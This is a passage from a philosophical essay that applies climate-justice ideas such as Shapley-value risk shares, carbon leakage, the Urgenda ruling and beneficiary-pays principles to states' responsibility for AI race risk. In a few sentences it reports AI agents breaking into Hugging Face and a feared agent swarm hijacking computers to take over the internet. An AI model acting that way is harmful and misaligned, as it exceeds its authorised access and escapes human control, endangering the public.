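An example with invented numbers shows what can go wrong when we try to divide AI risk between states. None of the economists above applies the method to states. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 6% if only state A races, 4% if only state B races, and 15% if both race.

Removing A from a race with B would lower the risk from 15% to 4%, so A adds 11 percentage points. Removing B would lower it from 15% to 6%, so B adds 9 points. These contributions sum to 20 points, but the total risk is only 15%. If we count only the risk each state would create alone, we get 6 points for A and 4 for B, which leaves 5 points attributed to neither.

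Those 5 points come from the race itself. A and B each cut corners when the other is racing, so neither alone causes them. Similarly, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, even a firm without rivals would develop its technology up to a certain point, and competition can push two firms beyond it.

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing what a group earns among its members. Imagine that the members join one at a time, note how much each adds when it joins, and average this over every possible order. The result is each member's *Shapley value*, and it can divide a risk as well as a profit. With two states there are two orders. If A enters first, it adds 6 points and B then adds 9. If B enters first, it adds 4 points and A then adds 11. So the shares are

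A: (6 + 11) / 2 = 8.5

B: (4 + 9) / 2 = 6.5

which add up to 15. The rule gives each state its own danger plus half of the 5 points from the race. Gan uses the same averaging to divide danger between causes. In his scenario, three racing laboratories create a 75% chance of catastrophe, against about 4% if they all followed one rule on speed. (These figures start from another group's illustrative forecast, so they are not estimates of the real risk.) Removing the contest for commercial leadership first closes over 90% of the gap, but averaging over both orders gives it only 65%. The rest comes from the fact that each laboratory bears only part of the danger it creates.

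The shares depend heavily on how the two states' racing interacts. The table compares the example with two others, in percentage points.

| How the dangers combine | Only A races | Only B races | Both race | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing makes both less careful | 6 | 4 | 15 | 8.5 | 6.5 |
| Each may fail independently | 6 | 4 | 9.8 | 5.9 | 3.9 |
| Either state creates the whole danger | 15 | 15 | 15 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

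In the middle row, the joint risk is slightly less than 6 plus 4 because the chance that both fail is counted only once. In the bottom row, neither state changes the risk by racing if the other is racing too. Each could use Sinnott-Armstrong's argument, and Ghanaians would face a 15% risk that apparently nobody had caused. Broome's method, which measures the difference a single act makes, doesn't avoid this result, but the Shapley value still assigns half the risk to each state.

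*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) models two countries that could choose a moratorium, and its result falls between the last two rows. It assumes that a winner that raced avoids catastrophe 85% of the time, and a winner that paused always avoids it. If two equally capable countries both race, the risk is 15%. If only one does, it wins more than half the time, so the risk is already between 7.5% and 15%. The second country to race then adds less than 7.5 points. In this model, one country's racing does not make the other more careless. If the experiment on unsafe choices is a better guide, the top row is closer to the truth.

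Splitting the extra 5 points equally is open to good objections. If B started the race and A reluctantly followed, A could reasonably ask B to take more of them. Dividing the whole danger in proportion to what each state would have done alone gives 9 points to A and 6 to B, which would favour B. The Shapley value measures contribution and doesn't account for motives, warnings or who went first.

Adding suppliers to the calculation can give the largest share to a country that is not racing. Suppose that neither A nor B could race without Dutch chip-making machines, and that the Netherlands does not race itself. Averaging over the six orders in which the three could join gives the Netherlands about 6.7 points, A 4.7 and B 3.7. Few people would accept the Dutch share as a measure of blame, but it does reflect how much the Dutch could do to stop the race. Carbon accountants face a similar choice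 when they assign emissions to the country that drills the oil, the one that burns it in a factory or the one that buys the product.

A state deciding whether to stop should ignore its Shapley share and consider how much stopping would lower the risk. For A, that is 11 points if B will race regardless. Shares that add up to the total are useful for other purposes, such as dividing the cost of a victims' fund or of safety research. A fund that charged the states for 11 and 9 points would collect money for 20 points of danger when there were only 15. That would give each state a strong reason to stop, but it would divide the bill unfairly.

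People in different countries also have different complaints. A Ghanaian could hold A responsible for 8.5 points and B for 6.5. A citizen of B could complain about A's 8.5, but her own government also endangers A's citizens, which Ghana's does not.

### What nobody can measure

Climate scientists can model the world without American emissions. Nobody can do the same for an AI race between states A and B, because estimating A's share of the danger requires knowing the risk if only A raced, if only B raced, and if both did. Even forecasters who estimate the total risk of an AI catastrophe rarely break it down this way.

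Uncertainty about the total doesn't change each state's share in the climate case, but with AI racing, a small disagreement about one unobservable number can change which state causes more of the danger. If the danger from A racing alone were 3% instead of 6%, and everything else stayed the same, A's share would fall to 7 points and B's would rise to 8.

Still, a rough division may be enough for some purposes. A court awarding damages would need numbers, but a diplomat could argue that the United States owes more than China because the United States has most of the computing power and the most advanced models. Such facts are only indirect evidence of risk, because a state could use a huge data centre mostly to answer customers' questions, and a small laboratory could release a dangerous model.

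### Few actors, most of them private

In one respect, each state's share of the danger is easier to judge for AI than for climate, because far fewer actors are involved. The historian Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two AI races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. No leading AI developer could claim that its contribution to the danger is negligible.

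With so few developers, investigators could also trace some failures. OpenAI, for example, identified its own agents as having broken into Hugging Face. After a limited disaster, investigators might learn from records which firm trained the system, where its computers were and which warnings the firm ignored.

A small number of rivals should find it easier to stop together, but the models offer only modest support for this. In Gan's scenario, if one laboratory slows to the pace that would be best for all, its rivals slow only part of the way. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing for ever can be self-sustaining when firms learn of each other's decisions very slowly. Still, a few dozen large data centres are much easier to monitor than a billion exhaust pipes.

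Most AI developers are private firms, which makes it less clear how much of the danger to attribute to a state. This problem hardly arises in carbon accounting, where the American total includes emissions from every American car, even though the government doesn't tell anyone to drive. If AI risk were counted the same way, the United States would be responsible for everything that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do on its territory.

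International law is narrower. Under the articles on state responsibility adopted in 2001 by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, a state is responsible for a private firm's conduct if it instructs, directs or controls that conduct, or later adopts it as its own. It is also responsible for the conduct of firms exercising governmental powers under its law. So if an American agency directed a laboratory to build a cyberweapon and the weapon escaped, the United States would be directly responsible. Publicly cheering firms on, or calling AI a race that the country must win, falls well short of direction. A state that did only that would be responsible only for its own failings, above all for not taking reasonable care over dangerous activities it had the power to control.

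These approaches can give very different results. Suppose that a country's firms create 6 points of danger, and that sensible safety rules would have cut this to 2. The state is responsible for all 6 points under a carbon-style count, but for only 4 under a test of reasonable care, because it could not have prevented the other 2 without banning the technology. If the danger of any advanced AI is unacceptable, reasonable care might require a ban, and the two approaches would then agree.

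Six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. It commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and, as Gan points out, lets them develop as fast as they like. A government that relies on such a promise has taken some care, but if the danger comes mostly from the speed of the race, the government has left most of it in place.

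Responsibility is also harder to assign because some of the chips that American companies own are in other countries. If an American firm lost control of a system it had trained in the United Arab Emirates, counting by territory would make the Emirates responsible, and counting by control of the firm would make the United States responsible. Each state should probably answer for what it could have stopped. The Emirates could have refused the data centre or cut off its electricity, and the United States could have regulated the company and restricted the export of its chips.

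## Is a state excused if rivals would go on, or if it needs the technology?

The Emirates could reply that if they had refused the data centre, the American firm would have built it in Saudi Arabia. Governments similarly say that other countries will burn coal anyway, so stopping would help nobody. They also say that their people need the energy. Both replies are meant as excuses, which Step 1 of the argument allows.

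### What happens when one country cuts its emissions

Suppose the Netherlands makes its steelmakers pay more for their emissions, and a Dutch mill closes. Builders still want steel, so a mill in a country with weaker rules may produce more. Economists call this *carbon leakage* and measure it as the rise in emissions abroad divided by the cut at home. Leakage can also occur through oil prices, because when some countries burn less oil, the world price falls and others burn more. At 100% leakage, the cut at home would not reduce global emissions.

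Most estimates are far lower. Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion compared 25 studies in 2014 and found average leakage of 14%, within a range of 5% to 25%. At that average, if a group of countries cut 100 tonnes, emissions elsewhere would rise by about 14 tonnes, for a net cut of 86. With a charge on the carbon in imports, like the one the European Union brought into force in 2026, the average fell to 6%. One outlier is Mustafa Babiker's 2005 calculation that leakage could reach 130% under some assumptions about how heavy industry competes, in which case cutting emissions would make warming worse. Studies of what actually happened are more reassuring. In 2019, Helene Naegele and Aleksandar Zaklan found no evidence that the EU's carbon market had caused leakage in European manufacturing, although carbon prices were low for much of the period they studied and many factories got their permits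 free.

The Dutch state used arguments of this kind against Urgenda, an environmental foundation that sued it for cutting emissions too slowly. The government had aimed to cut them by 30% between 1990 and 2020, but after 2011 it settled for an EU-wide target of 20%. In *Urgenda v Netherlands* (2019), the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order to cut them by at least 25%. According to International IDEA's *Urgenda Foundation v State of the Netherlands*, the state has since complied, though the pandemic helped by reducing traffic in 2020.

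The Dutch state argued that its emissions were tiny on a world scale and that other countries would keep emitting. The judges answered that any country could use this argument to escape its responsibility. If courts reject it, they said, each country can be held to its own share, and all countries are then most likely to do their part. They added that the world can emit only a limited amount of carbon before warming becomes dangerous, so every cut leaves more room and "no reduction is negligible."

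The state also warned of leakage, meaning that companies would move abroad and take their emissions with them, but the lower court found that it had offered no proof of this. The state's other defence was that the EU's carbon market caps total emissions from power stations and heavy industry and lets firms trade permits under the cap. If a Dutch plant needed fewer permits, a Polish plant could buy them, so emissions would move rather than fall. The judges replied that nobody could simply assume other members would do less, and that the Dutch were lagging far behind countries such as Germany and Denmark.

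That answer is weaker than the others. If the cap is fixed and firms use every permit, a Dutch cut leaves the total unchanged, however much Germany is doing. A cut lowers the total only if leakage is below 100%. The estimates support that condition, but it is not true by definition. The judges' point about evasion does not have this weakness, because it concerns what would happen if every country could use the same excuse.

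The ruling is also limited because the court based the duty on the European Convention on Human Rights and the rights of people living in the Netherlands. It rejected futility as a defence against claims by the state's own residents, but did not decide whether a Tuvaluan could have brought the case.

### The argument over slowing down

The usual AI version of this defence is that a rival would build the same system with less care. Amodei (2026) accepts part of it in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, even though he calls for a slowdown. He wrote in September that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown how badly a swarm of AI agents could behave. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the internet by hijacking huge numbers of computers. He wanted independent evaluators inside AI companies, then agreed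 limits on how fast firms in democracies advance, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments.

Amodei did not want to stop building AI, arguing that this would deprive people of its benefits or leave it in the hands of authoritarian powers. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he opposed any slowdown that would let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies, and that he supported limits on selling advanced chips to China. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a halt "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic takes the same position in *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, which holds that democracies must lead in developing and using AI.

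The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported a slowdown, but President Trump rejected it the day after Amodei's first essay. He told reporters in Ireland that the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins". He accepted that some regulation was necessary but named no rules, and he said that winning would help deal with the risks, according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* also reports that he called the companies' warnings a hoax. His former AI adviser David Sacks told the companies to slow down on their own if their models scared them, and accused Amodei of seeking rules that would hold back newer competitors.

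The Chinese response was hostile too. In the newsletter essay *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto reports that Xi called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", and quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, describing it as an attempt to curb China's AI development and keep an American monopoly. Both remarks express a suspicion that the Americans want to slow China and stay ahead themselves, but neither is a promise to race on regardless. Amodei's conditions give some grounds for the suspicion.

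### What would make it a good excuse?

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons. George is offered a job developing them, and if he refuses, a keener chemist will take it. Someone who looks only at consequences would tell George to accept and work slowly. Williams thought this ignored how much it matters to George that he himself would be making the weapons. But even if George should accept, he would have no excuse for working as fast as he could, or for taking the job if there were no keener chemist.

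A racing state that says its rival would do the same is claiming to be in George's position. The claim excuses it only if the rival would build the system about as soon and at least as dangerously, whatever the racing state did. Otherwise, the racing state has affected the danger that foreigners face.

If the leading state slowed down, its rival would probably develop the technology later. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an analysis in a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates that China's lag of six or seven months would be thirteen or fourteen if its laboratories could not learn from American progress. They do so partly through *distillation*, training a model on the answers of a better one, and partly by copying methods or buying training data once it has become cheap. The larger figure builds on an estimate by IFP, an American think tank, that the American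 advantage in computing power is enough for a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation cuts that lead in half.

These figures are rough, and the analyst added an allowance for models that American firms have built but not released. Chinese firms may also find ways around their chip shortage. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* cites a forecast that Huawei, China's main chip designer, would reach only 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026. Chinese laboratories stayed close to the frontier anyway, which Anthropic attributes partly to smuggled chips and American computing power in foreign data centres. Even a seven-month delay has value, though. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

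Whether the rival would be more dangerous depends on which danger is meant. Amodei's fear of authoritarian power is mainly about what a government would do with an obedient AI, which is a serious worry, especially for Taiwan. But for a Ghanaian who fears that AI will escape human control, what matters is how carefully a firm trains and tests its systems, and the American record on this is not reassuring. Amodei admits that incidents similar to the Hugging Face attack, but milder, have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) notes that nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds at which a model requires extra caution, but that they have no common benchmark.

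Bauschard doubts that a Chinese lead would be as dangerous as Amodei believes, and calls the claim "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in AI models would turn into military domination when factories, energy and alliances also count. He also asks why we should assume that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to make all of those irrelevant.

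The last condition, that the rival would go on whatever the racing state did, is the hardest to meet. If Chinese firms learn from American models, American racing makes Chinese AI better. In climate policy, this kind of influence has also done good, as when German solar subsidies helped make panels cheap and other countries then bought them. Governments may also race because they see each other racing. If the United States would stop if China did, and China would stop if the United States did, then neither can truthfully say that the other would go on regardless.

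Nobody knows whether China would follow an American pause, since the United States has never tried one. The Dutch judges faced a similar gap in the evidence on leakage and decided that point against the state, which was using leakage as an excuse. The judges were not considering AI, but their rule, if applied to it, would require the racing state to show that its rival would go on.

### A tonne avoided and a step back

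Carbon is the easier case because one country can act without knowing much about the others. At 14% leakage, each tonne of emissions the Netherlands avoids reduces world emissions by 0.86 tonnes, whatever India does with its coal. A state that slows down in an AI race may reduce the risk, but it may also let someone worse take the lead.

Suppose two states are racing to build an advanced system and the first to finish settles the outcome, as in the race models of Armstrong and colleagues. To use invented numbers, the leading state's system has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe if the state rushes and a 3% chance if it slows down. But slowing down makes it more likely that the rival finishes first.

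| What the leading state does | Chance that the rival is first | Total danger if the rival's system has a 10% risk | Total danger if the rival's system has a 5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rushes | 10% | 5.5% | 5.0% |
| Slows, and the rival gains a little | 25% | 4.8% | 3.5% |
| Slows, and the rival gains a lot | 40% | 5.8% | 3.8% |

If the rival is no more dangerous than the leading state is when it rushes, slowing down helps in both cases. If the rival is twice as dangerous, slowing down helps only while the rival's chance of being first stays below about 36%. So a government that sincerely wants to protect foreigners could have a reason to keep its lead, and no carbon emitter has a reason like that. But the reason depends entirely on estimates that the government has an interest in exaggerating.

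How much the state slows down also matters. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), who works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, assesses Amodei's proposal that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. He estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. He stresses that both figures are highly uncertain, but both are shorter than the American lead, so the United States could probably adopt the rule without falling behind, even if China changed nothing.

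ChinaTalk reaches a similar view for a different reason. If American firms held back new models for six months of safety tests, Chinese laboratories would go six months without those models to learn from, so the gap might not change much. Restricting computing power would reduce the United States' lead, but probably not eliminate it.

The defence is more convincing against a demand for a long halt. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and that the American lead is much shorter than that. He would pause AI research now, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing. Amodei rejects a pause, but both think the United States can slow down somewhat before any treaty exists.

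### Subsistence and luxury emissions

A government may also admit that its activity endangers foreigners and plead that its people cannot do without it. Shue supplied the standard way to judge this plea in a 1993 article that distinguishes *subsistence emissions*, such as those from a family burning wood to cook its only meal, from *luxury emissions*, such as those from a family flying abroad for a weekend. He argued that it is unfair to ask some people to give up necessities so that others can keep their luxuries. Two years earlier, the Indian environmentalists Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain had objected to treating methane from the rice fields of poor farmers in Thailand or West Bengal like exhaust from big cars in rich countries.

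The line between luxury and need is blurry. A car is a luxury in Amsterdam but may be the only way to reach a hospital in rural Montana. The philosopher Tim Hayward argued in 2007 that people have a right to food and warmth but not to the emissions from producing them, because they could get the same things in another way. If solar panels can light a village, its need for light no longer justifies a coal plant. But someone has to pay for the panels, and a poor country can reasonably say it shouldn't have to.

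Shue's distinction is not about AI, but it can be applied to AI by asking whether the technology meets a basic need, and whether meeting that need requires the dangerous activity or only something already available.

Medicine meets a basic need. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, some of those cures may depend on better systems than today's. But many deaths in poor countries come from diseases that doctors already know how to treat. A clinic in northern Ghana without a radiologist could use an existing model to read its X-rays if it had electricity and an X-ray machine.

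Farming advice, translation and teaching are similar. Poor people need these services to be cheap and to work in their own language, and a company can improve both without building a more powerful system. China's plans suggest that governments believe this. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, China's national programmes aim to bring AI into health care, drug discovery and education, even though its best models are several months behind the most advanced ones. These programmes are still plans, but they would make little sense if only the most advanced model were good enough.

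A defender of racing could answer that discoveries are unpredictable. A general-purpose system built to write software might also find a malaria vaccine, and profits from luxury uses might pay for it. This is possible, and it was also true of fossil fuels, which powered the factories that made the first antibiotics. But it is a reason to continue some research, not to do it as fast as competition drives it.

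The excuse also depends on whose need it is. India's case at the Paris conference rested on the poverty of Indians. The United States is rich, so when its government or companies cite poor people's diseases to justify developing AI, they are appealing to somebody else's need. An American power company could not defend its coal plants by citing the needs of villages in Bihar unless it was sending them the electricity.

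### Protection against attack

Defence gives a state its strongest claim to need to race. Amodei expects AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. If hostile governments or criminals have AI that can find weaknesses in software, hospitals and power grids need tools that find them first, and last year's model may not be good enough. A country therefore needs more protection as its attackers become more capable, whereas its need for food stays much the same from year to year.

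Air conditioning in Delhi is also hard to classify under Shue's distinction between subsistence and luxury emissions. It keeps people alive in heatwaves, so its emissions look like subsistence emissions, but other people's emissions helped create the need for it. In AI, the state that claims the need may have created it. American firms have built many of the systems Americans now want protection from, and each American advance that Chinese laboratories copy gives Americans more to defend against.

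Even a real need for defence justifies only what defence requires. A state may have to match its attackers, but it need not stay as far ahead of them as possible. It could also give priority to defensive uses, for example by letting hospitals use a new model to repair their systems before the firm sells it to everyone. Ghana also has hospitals and power grids to protect, but no laboratory that could build such a model. If a government pleads self-defence but leaves Ghana exposed to the abilities it has helped to create, it ignores in others the same need it claims for its own people.

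### Offering to stop if others do

A state that races only because its rival does should be willing to stop if the rival stops, and a state that isn't willing has some other reason for racing. The futility defence doesn't cover President Trump's stated wish to keep the lead, because a leader could want that even if the rival offered to stop.

Several proposals are conditional offers. Researchers at Fudan University describe an Anthropic report that discusses a possible pause if well-resourced laboratories in several countries stop under the same conditions and others can verify it. They infer that both the United States and China would have to take part. According to IFP, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination. IFP recommends using the American dialogue with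 China to prepare verification methods. A state that prepares them now can make a credible offer later, and it loses little if the other side refuses.

In November 2024 the two governments set a modest precedent by agreeing that AI should not make decisions about the use of nuclear weapons. The Korea Times points out that they remained rivals. But that promise required little of either side, whereas a slowdown would require both to give up something they value.

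Whether China would agree to a freeze could also depend on the terms. A freeze would preserve the American lead, and limits on chip exports would make it harder for China to catch up afterwards. India resisted tight climate limits for a similar reason. In a newspaper letter, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci doubts that China will negotiate after Amodei has called it a "grave danger". He would start from what both sides stand to lose, as in the Cold War talks on limiting nuclear missiles. If the United States wants to use Chinese refusal as an excuse, it should make an offer that China could accept, perhaps by relaxing some chip controls in return for inspections.

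If China refused such an offer, the United States would have a much better case for going on. But that case would only be for going as fast as necessary to keep a more dangerous rival from getting the technology first, not for skipping waiting periods and safety tests that the American lead leaves time for. It also wouldn't settle what the United States owes the Ghanaian. A hiker who breaks into a cabin to survive a blizzard does nothing wrong, but most people think he should pay for the door. By the same reasoning, a state that must endanger foreigners to protect itself should share its defences with them, and also the medicines if it has used them to justify the risk.

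## Must those who profit pay, even if they did no wrong?

The hiker should pay for the cabin door because he broke it. Suppose he disappears, and the owner learns that a second hiker found the door open an hour later and survived the night inside. She broke nothing, but she would have died if he hadn't broken the door. It isn't obvious whether she owes the owner anything.

Climate philosophers face a similar puzzle on a larger scale. They usually start from the *polluter-pays principle*, under which those who caused a harm should bear its cost. But many of the people who burned the coal are dead, and many could not have known what it would do. Some of the states that governed them, such as the Soviet Union, no longer exist. The heirs of those who burned the coal live in rich countries with railways and universities that it helped to build. Some philosophers have therefore turned to the *beneficiary-pays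 principle*, under which those who gained from the harmful activity should bear the cost, even if they did not cause the harm.

Some past emitters have died and cannot pay, but this is a smaller problem than it seems. Caney (2010), in *Climate change and the duties of the advantaged*, notes that half of the carbon released since 1751 by burning fossil fuels and making cement has entered the air since the mid-1970s. Many of the people responsible for that half are still alive and could pay.

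### Living on the interest from stolen money

The political theorist Edward Page, one of the principle's main defenders, argues in *Give it up for climate change* (2012) that the states that benefit most from the activities behind climate change should bear most of the cost of preventing it. He relies on the legal idea of *unjust enrichment*, under which someone who receives money by mistake may have to return it, even though she did nothing wrong.

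In *Climatic Justice and the Fair Distribution of Atmospheric Burdens* (2011), Page argues that rich states used more than their fair share of the atmosphere's limited capacity to absorb greenhouse gas without harm to people. He compares these states to people who receive the interest on property that others stole. Such people are at fault if they go on enjoying the interest and do nothing for the victims. Their duty ends when they have put the injustice right or when their gains run out.

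Daniel Butt, in *‘A Doctrine Quite New and Altogether Untenable’* (2014), also holds that people can acquire duties of repair by benefiting from injustice, even if they never asked for the benefits. *Skepticism about Beneficiary Pays*, which defends the principle despite its title, quotes his argument that someone who condemns a theft but refuses to help undo its effects because he has gained from them undermines his own condemnation.

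### When keeping a gain prolongs the harm

Barry and Wiens argue in *Benefiting from Wrongdoing and Sustaining Wrongful Harm* that gaining from a wrong is not enough to create a duty. In one of their cases, Bill steals John's car, gives it to Susan, who knows nothing about the theft, and disappears. Susan has to return the car. In another, a terrorist's bomb drives two strangers into a café, where they meet and later start a very profitable business. The two gained from the crime, but it seems far-fetched to say that they owe the injured a share of the profits.

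Susan prolongs the wrong done to John by keeping the car, whereas the business partners hold nothing that the victims have a claim to. If Bill compensated John, Susan could keep the car, at least as far as John was concerned. Barry and Wiens conclude that innocent beneficiaries owe a victim something only if receiving and keeping the gain sustains a wrongful harm.

People who profit from an unjust institution can owe something to those it wrongs, even if they did no wrong themselves. Suppose a law firm's senior members make it harder for women to be promoted. No woman can say that a particular job was hers, but the men who were promoted under this system owe the women something until the firm has put things right. Men who had the same advantage but gained nothing from it have no such special duty.

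On this view, the second hiker is more like the business partners than like Susan. The hiker has nothing that belongs to the cabin's owner, so she owes him nothing special, though she might want to help.

### Does the gain have to come from a wrong?

Butt's argument and that of Barry and Wiens both start from a wrongful act. They are hard to apply to climate change because many early emitters were blameless. A broader version of the principle that those who profit should pay requires only that the profit came from the activity that did the harm.

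*Skepticism about Beneficiary Pays* contains an example that supports the broader version. Two villages fish in one river, and neither has reason to think the fish could run out. The upstream village catches a great many and stores them in the snow. Eventually the downstream village goes hungry. Although the upstream villagers are blameless, it seems clear they should hand over some of their store. If they had given the fish to a neighbouring town, that town should hand over some too.

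A critic could reply that anyone with plenty of food should feed the hungry, wherever the food came from. That explains why the town should give something, but not why it should give more than an equally rich town whose food came from another river. If the two towns seem to have different duties, the source of the gain affects what a town owes, even when nobody did wrong.

If people owe payment only for gains that come from a wrong, the beneficiary-pays principle cannot help show that AI racing wrongs foreigners. It can only help decide who pays once another argument has shown that. If gains from a harmful activity are enough, people who profited from the race could owe something even if the racing state had a perfect excuse, such as a rival that would have kept racing regardless.

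But the broader version includes too many people. Companies that sell protection against cyberattacks will earn more if AI makes attacks worse, and few people would say they owe the victims a share. Barry and Wiens give a similar case. Bill steals John's car, and John buys another from Susan at the market price. Susan gains from the theft but owes John nothing. A defender of the broader version therefore has to say which gains come from the harmful activity itself and which come from supplying what its victims need.

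AI raises a further difficulty because no AI catastrophe has happened. Barry and Wiens write about harms that victims have already suffered, but a Ghanaian at risk from AI, unlike the owner of a stolen car, has not yet lost anything that could be returned to her. Their argument covers her only if people have a right not to face grave danger without their consent. If they do, racing violates that right for as long as it continues, and those who profit from the lax rules that allow it resemble the promoted men in the law firm. Page's view partly allows for this, since he counts payment for exposure to a future risk as compensation.

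### Caney's objections and his alternative

One of Caney's objections to the beneficiary-pays principle, made in 2006, is that nobody alive today would have been born without the industrial revolution, because different couples would have met and had different children. He concludes that it makes no sense to call people alive today better off because of industrialisation. Page replies that states don't depend on such accidents the way people do, so Britain can have benefited even if no living Briton has. Another reply is that people can receive good things, such as electricity and hospitals, without being better off than they would otherwise have been.

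Caney also thinks it would be unfair to charge the living for gains that mostly went to the dead. *Skepticism about Beneficiary Pays* answers that the living need only give up some of the gains they enjoy. Neither objection is a serious problem in the case of AI, because the gains are recent and most people receiving them were alive before the race began.

Carl Knight's objection to the principle that beneficiaries should pay applies to AI as much as to climate. He thinks luck better explains the cases used to support it, and that it is unfair to ask more of someone who gained from an injustice than of someone equally lucky in another way. The usual reply is that someone who gains from an injustice owes its victim, not unlucky people in general. But philosophers still disagree about whether the principle is about repair. *On corrective and distributive requirements* (2025) defends it only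 as a principle for sharing benefits and burdens fairly, and *Should the beneficiaries pay?* rejects it altogether.

Caney would make polluters pay unless this pushed them below a decent standard of living. That leaves the emissions of the dead and the poor, along with any warming that humans did not cause. He calls these "the Remainder" and argues that the rich should pay for them, which is the *ability-to-pay principle*. If the rich do not pay, the cost will fall on the poor or on the victims, who have much better grounds for complaint than the rich would.

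Gains still matter in Caney's account. Two equally rich people can both object that high taxes restrict their freedom and discourage work. But if one of them got her money in a way that damaged the climate, only the other can add that she came by hers justly. So Caney asks more of those whose wealth came about unjustly. He also uses gains to limit what blameless polluters owe. If a man steps on a patch of ground and unknowingly causes harm on the other side of the world, it would be unfair to charge him. But if the step also made him money, Caney thinks he should pay, up to the amount he gained.

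So Caney and Page disagree less than they appear to, because Page himself combines the three principles. He exempts the poorest states, divides the cost among the rest according to their emissions, and raises or lowers each state's bill according to how much it has gained.

### Sixty units of protection

An example with invented numbers shows where the principles differ. Suppose a racing state gains 100, a trading partner that builds nothing gains 20, and a third state gains nothing. Protection against the danger costs 60. To apply the ability-to-pay principle, suppose also that the states' total wealth is 1,000, 600 and 400, respectively.

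| Who pays | Racing state | Trading partner | Third state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those who caused the danger | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Those who gained, in proportion | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| Everyone, in proportion to wealth | 30 | 18 | 12 |

If states pay in proportion to their gains, both beneficiaries give up half of what they gained. If the state that caused the danger pays, its partner keeps its whole gain of 20. If states pay in proportion to their wealth, the third state pays 12 to protect itself from a danger it neither caused nor profited from. Caney would not want this result, because he uses wealth to assign only those costs that polluters cannot or should not bear, and this racing state can easily afford 60.

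If protection cost 150, a duty capped at the gains would raise only 120, leaving 30 for someone else to pay. If the racing state refused to pay the original 60, the partner could owe at most the 20 it gained.

But the partner is also in danger. Suppose that, without protection, the danger is as bad for each state as losing 30. The partner then loses 10 overall from the race, so asking it for 10 more would mean charging a victim. If only net gainers pay, the racing state, with a net gain of 70, pays the whole 60, just as it would if whoever caused the danger had to pay. It may still be fair to ask the partner to contribute once the protection is in place, since it would then enjoy its 20 in safety, but it would be paying to remove a danger that somebody else created.

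*Skepticism about Beneficiary Pays* takes a stricter view of people who gain something from an injustice but lose overall. Some white-owned businesses in South Africa said they would have been better off without apartheid, yet it seems right that they should pay for having profited from it. But apartheid was not aimed at them, whereas the trading partner faces the same danger as everyone else.

### Who gains from the AI race?

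These philosophers write about emissions or about wrongdoing in general, so applying their principles to AI extends their arguments. Those who gain from AI include shareholders, states that make chips or host data centres, and foreign users.

Shareholders have the clearest duty to pay. Part of their profit depends on rules that let firms endanger foreigners without insuring them. Norway builds none of the leading models, but its state investment fund owns shares in Nvidia and Microsoft. Such investors can hardly claim innocence, because the heads of AI companies have publicly warned of the danger. Barry and Wiens accept that an innocent recipient who has built her life around a gift may owe less, or even nothing, but not if she suspected something was wrong with it. A retired teacher who has already spent her pension could use that defence more easily than the managers of her pension fund.

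The Netherlands, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates gain from selling chip-making machines, chips and sites for data centres. But they also help make the race possible, so they would probably owe something even without the beneficiary-pays principle. Barry and Wiens assume that the beneficiaries they discuss played no part in the wrong. Holding these states responsible both for contributing and for benefiting could also make them pay twice for the same thing, unless one principle takes priority.

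Foreign users have the weakest duty to pay. They already pay for what they use, most gain little, and they bear the danger too. Charging a Kenyan student extra for using a chatbot would be like charging the trading partner, but harsher.

In climate policy, nobody can say how much of a country's wealth came from emissions. A modern hospital, for example, depends on electricity that came from coal, but also on the discovery of germs. Page therefore suggests using the value of a country's buildings, machines and other produced assets per person as a substitute. In 1994 this was about $62,000 in North America and $4,000 in South Asia, against a world median of $12,000. The measure is crude because it counts a factory that ran on hydropower as much as one that burned coal.

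Some gains from AI are much easier to trace than those from coal. A few firms sell most of the chips and computing power, and their accounts record what they earn. Tax authorities could follow the money to shareholders and suppliers now, while it is still fairly concentrated. The gains of a bank that uses AI to handle its paperwork are harder to trace, and in twenty years AI may be as hard to separate from the rest of the economy as coal is.

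Even perfect accounts wouldn't show how much of the gain came from racing. If a firm earns 100 in a race and would have earned 70 at a careful pace, the race brought it only 30, and nobody can observe the 70. This matters less if all rapid development of advanced AI is wrong, because the whole 100 would then come from wrongdoing.

The beneficiary-pays principle is also less necessary for AI than for carbon emissions, because the firms and governments that are racing still exist, know about the danger and can pay. It would matter more if a laboratory caused a limited disaster and went bankrupt, since the victims could then seek compensation from investors who had already received dividends.

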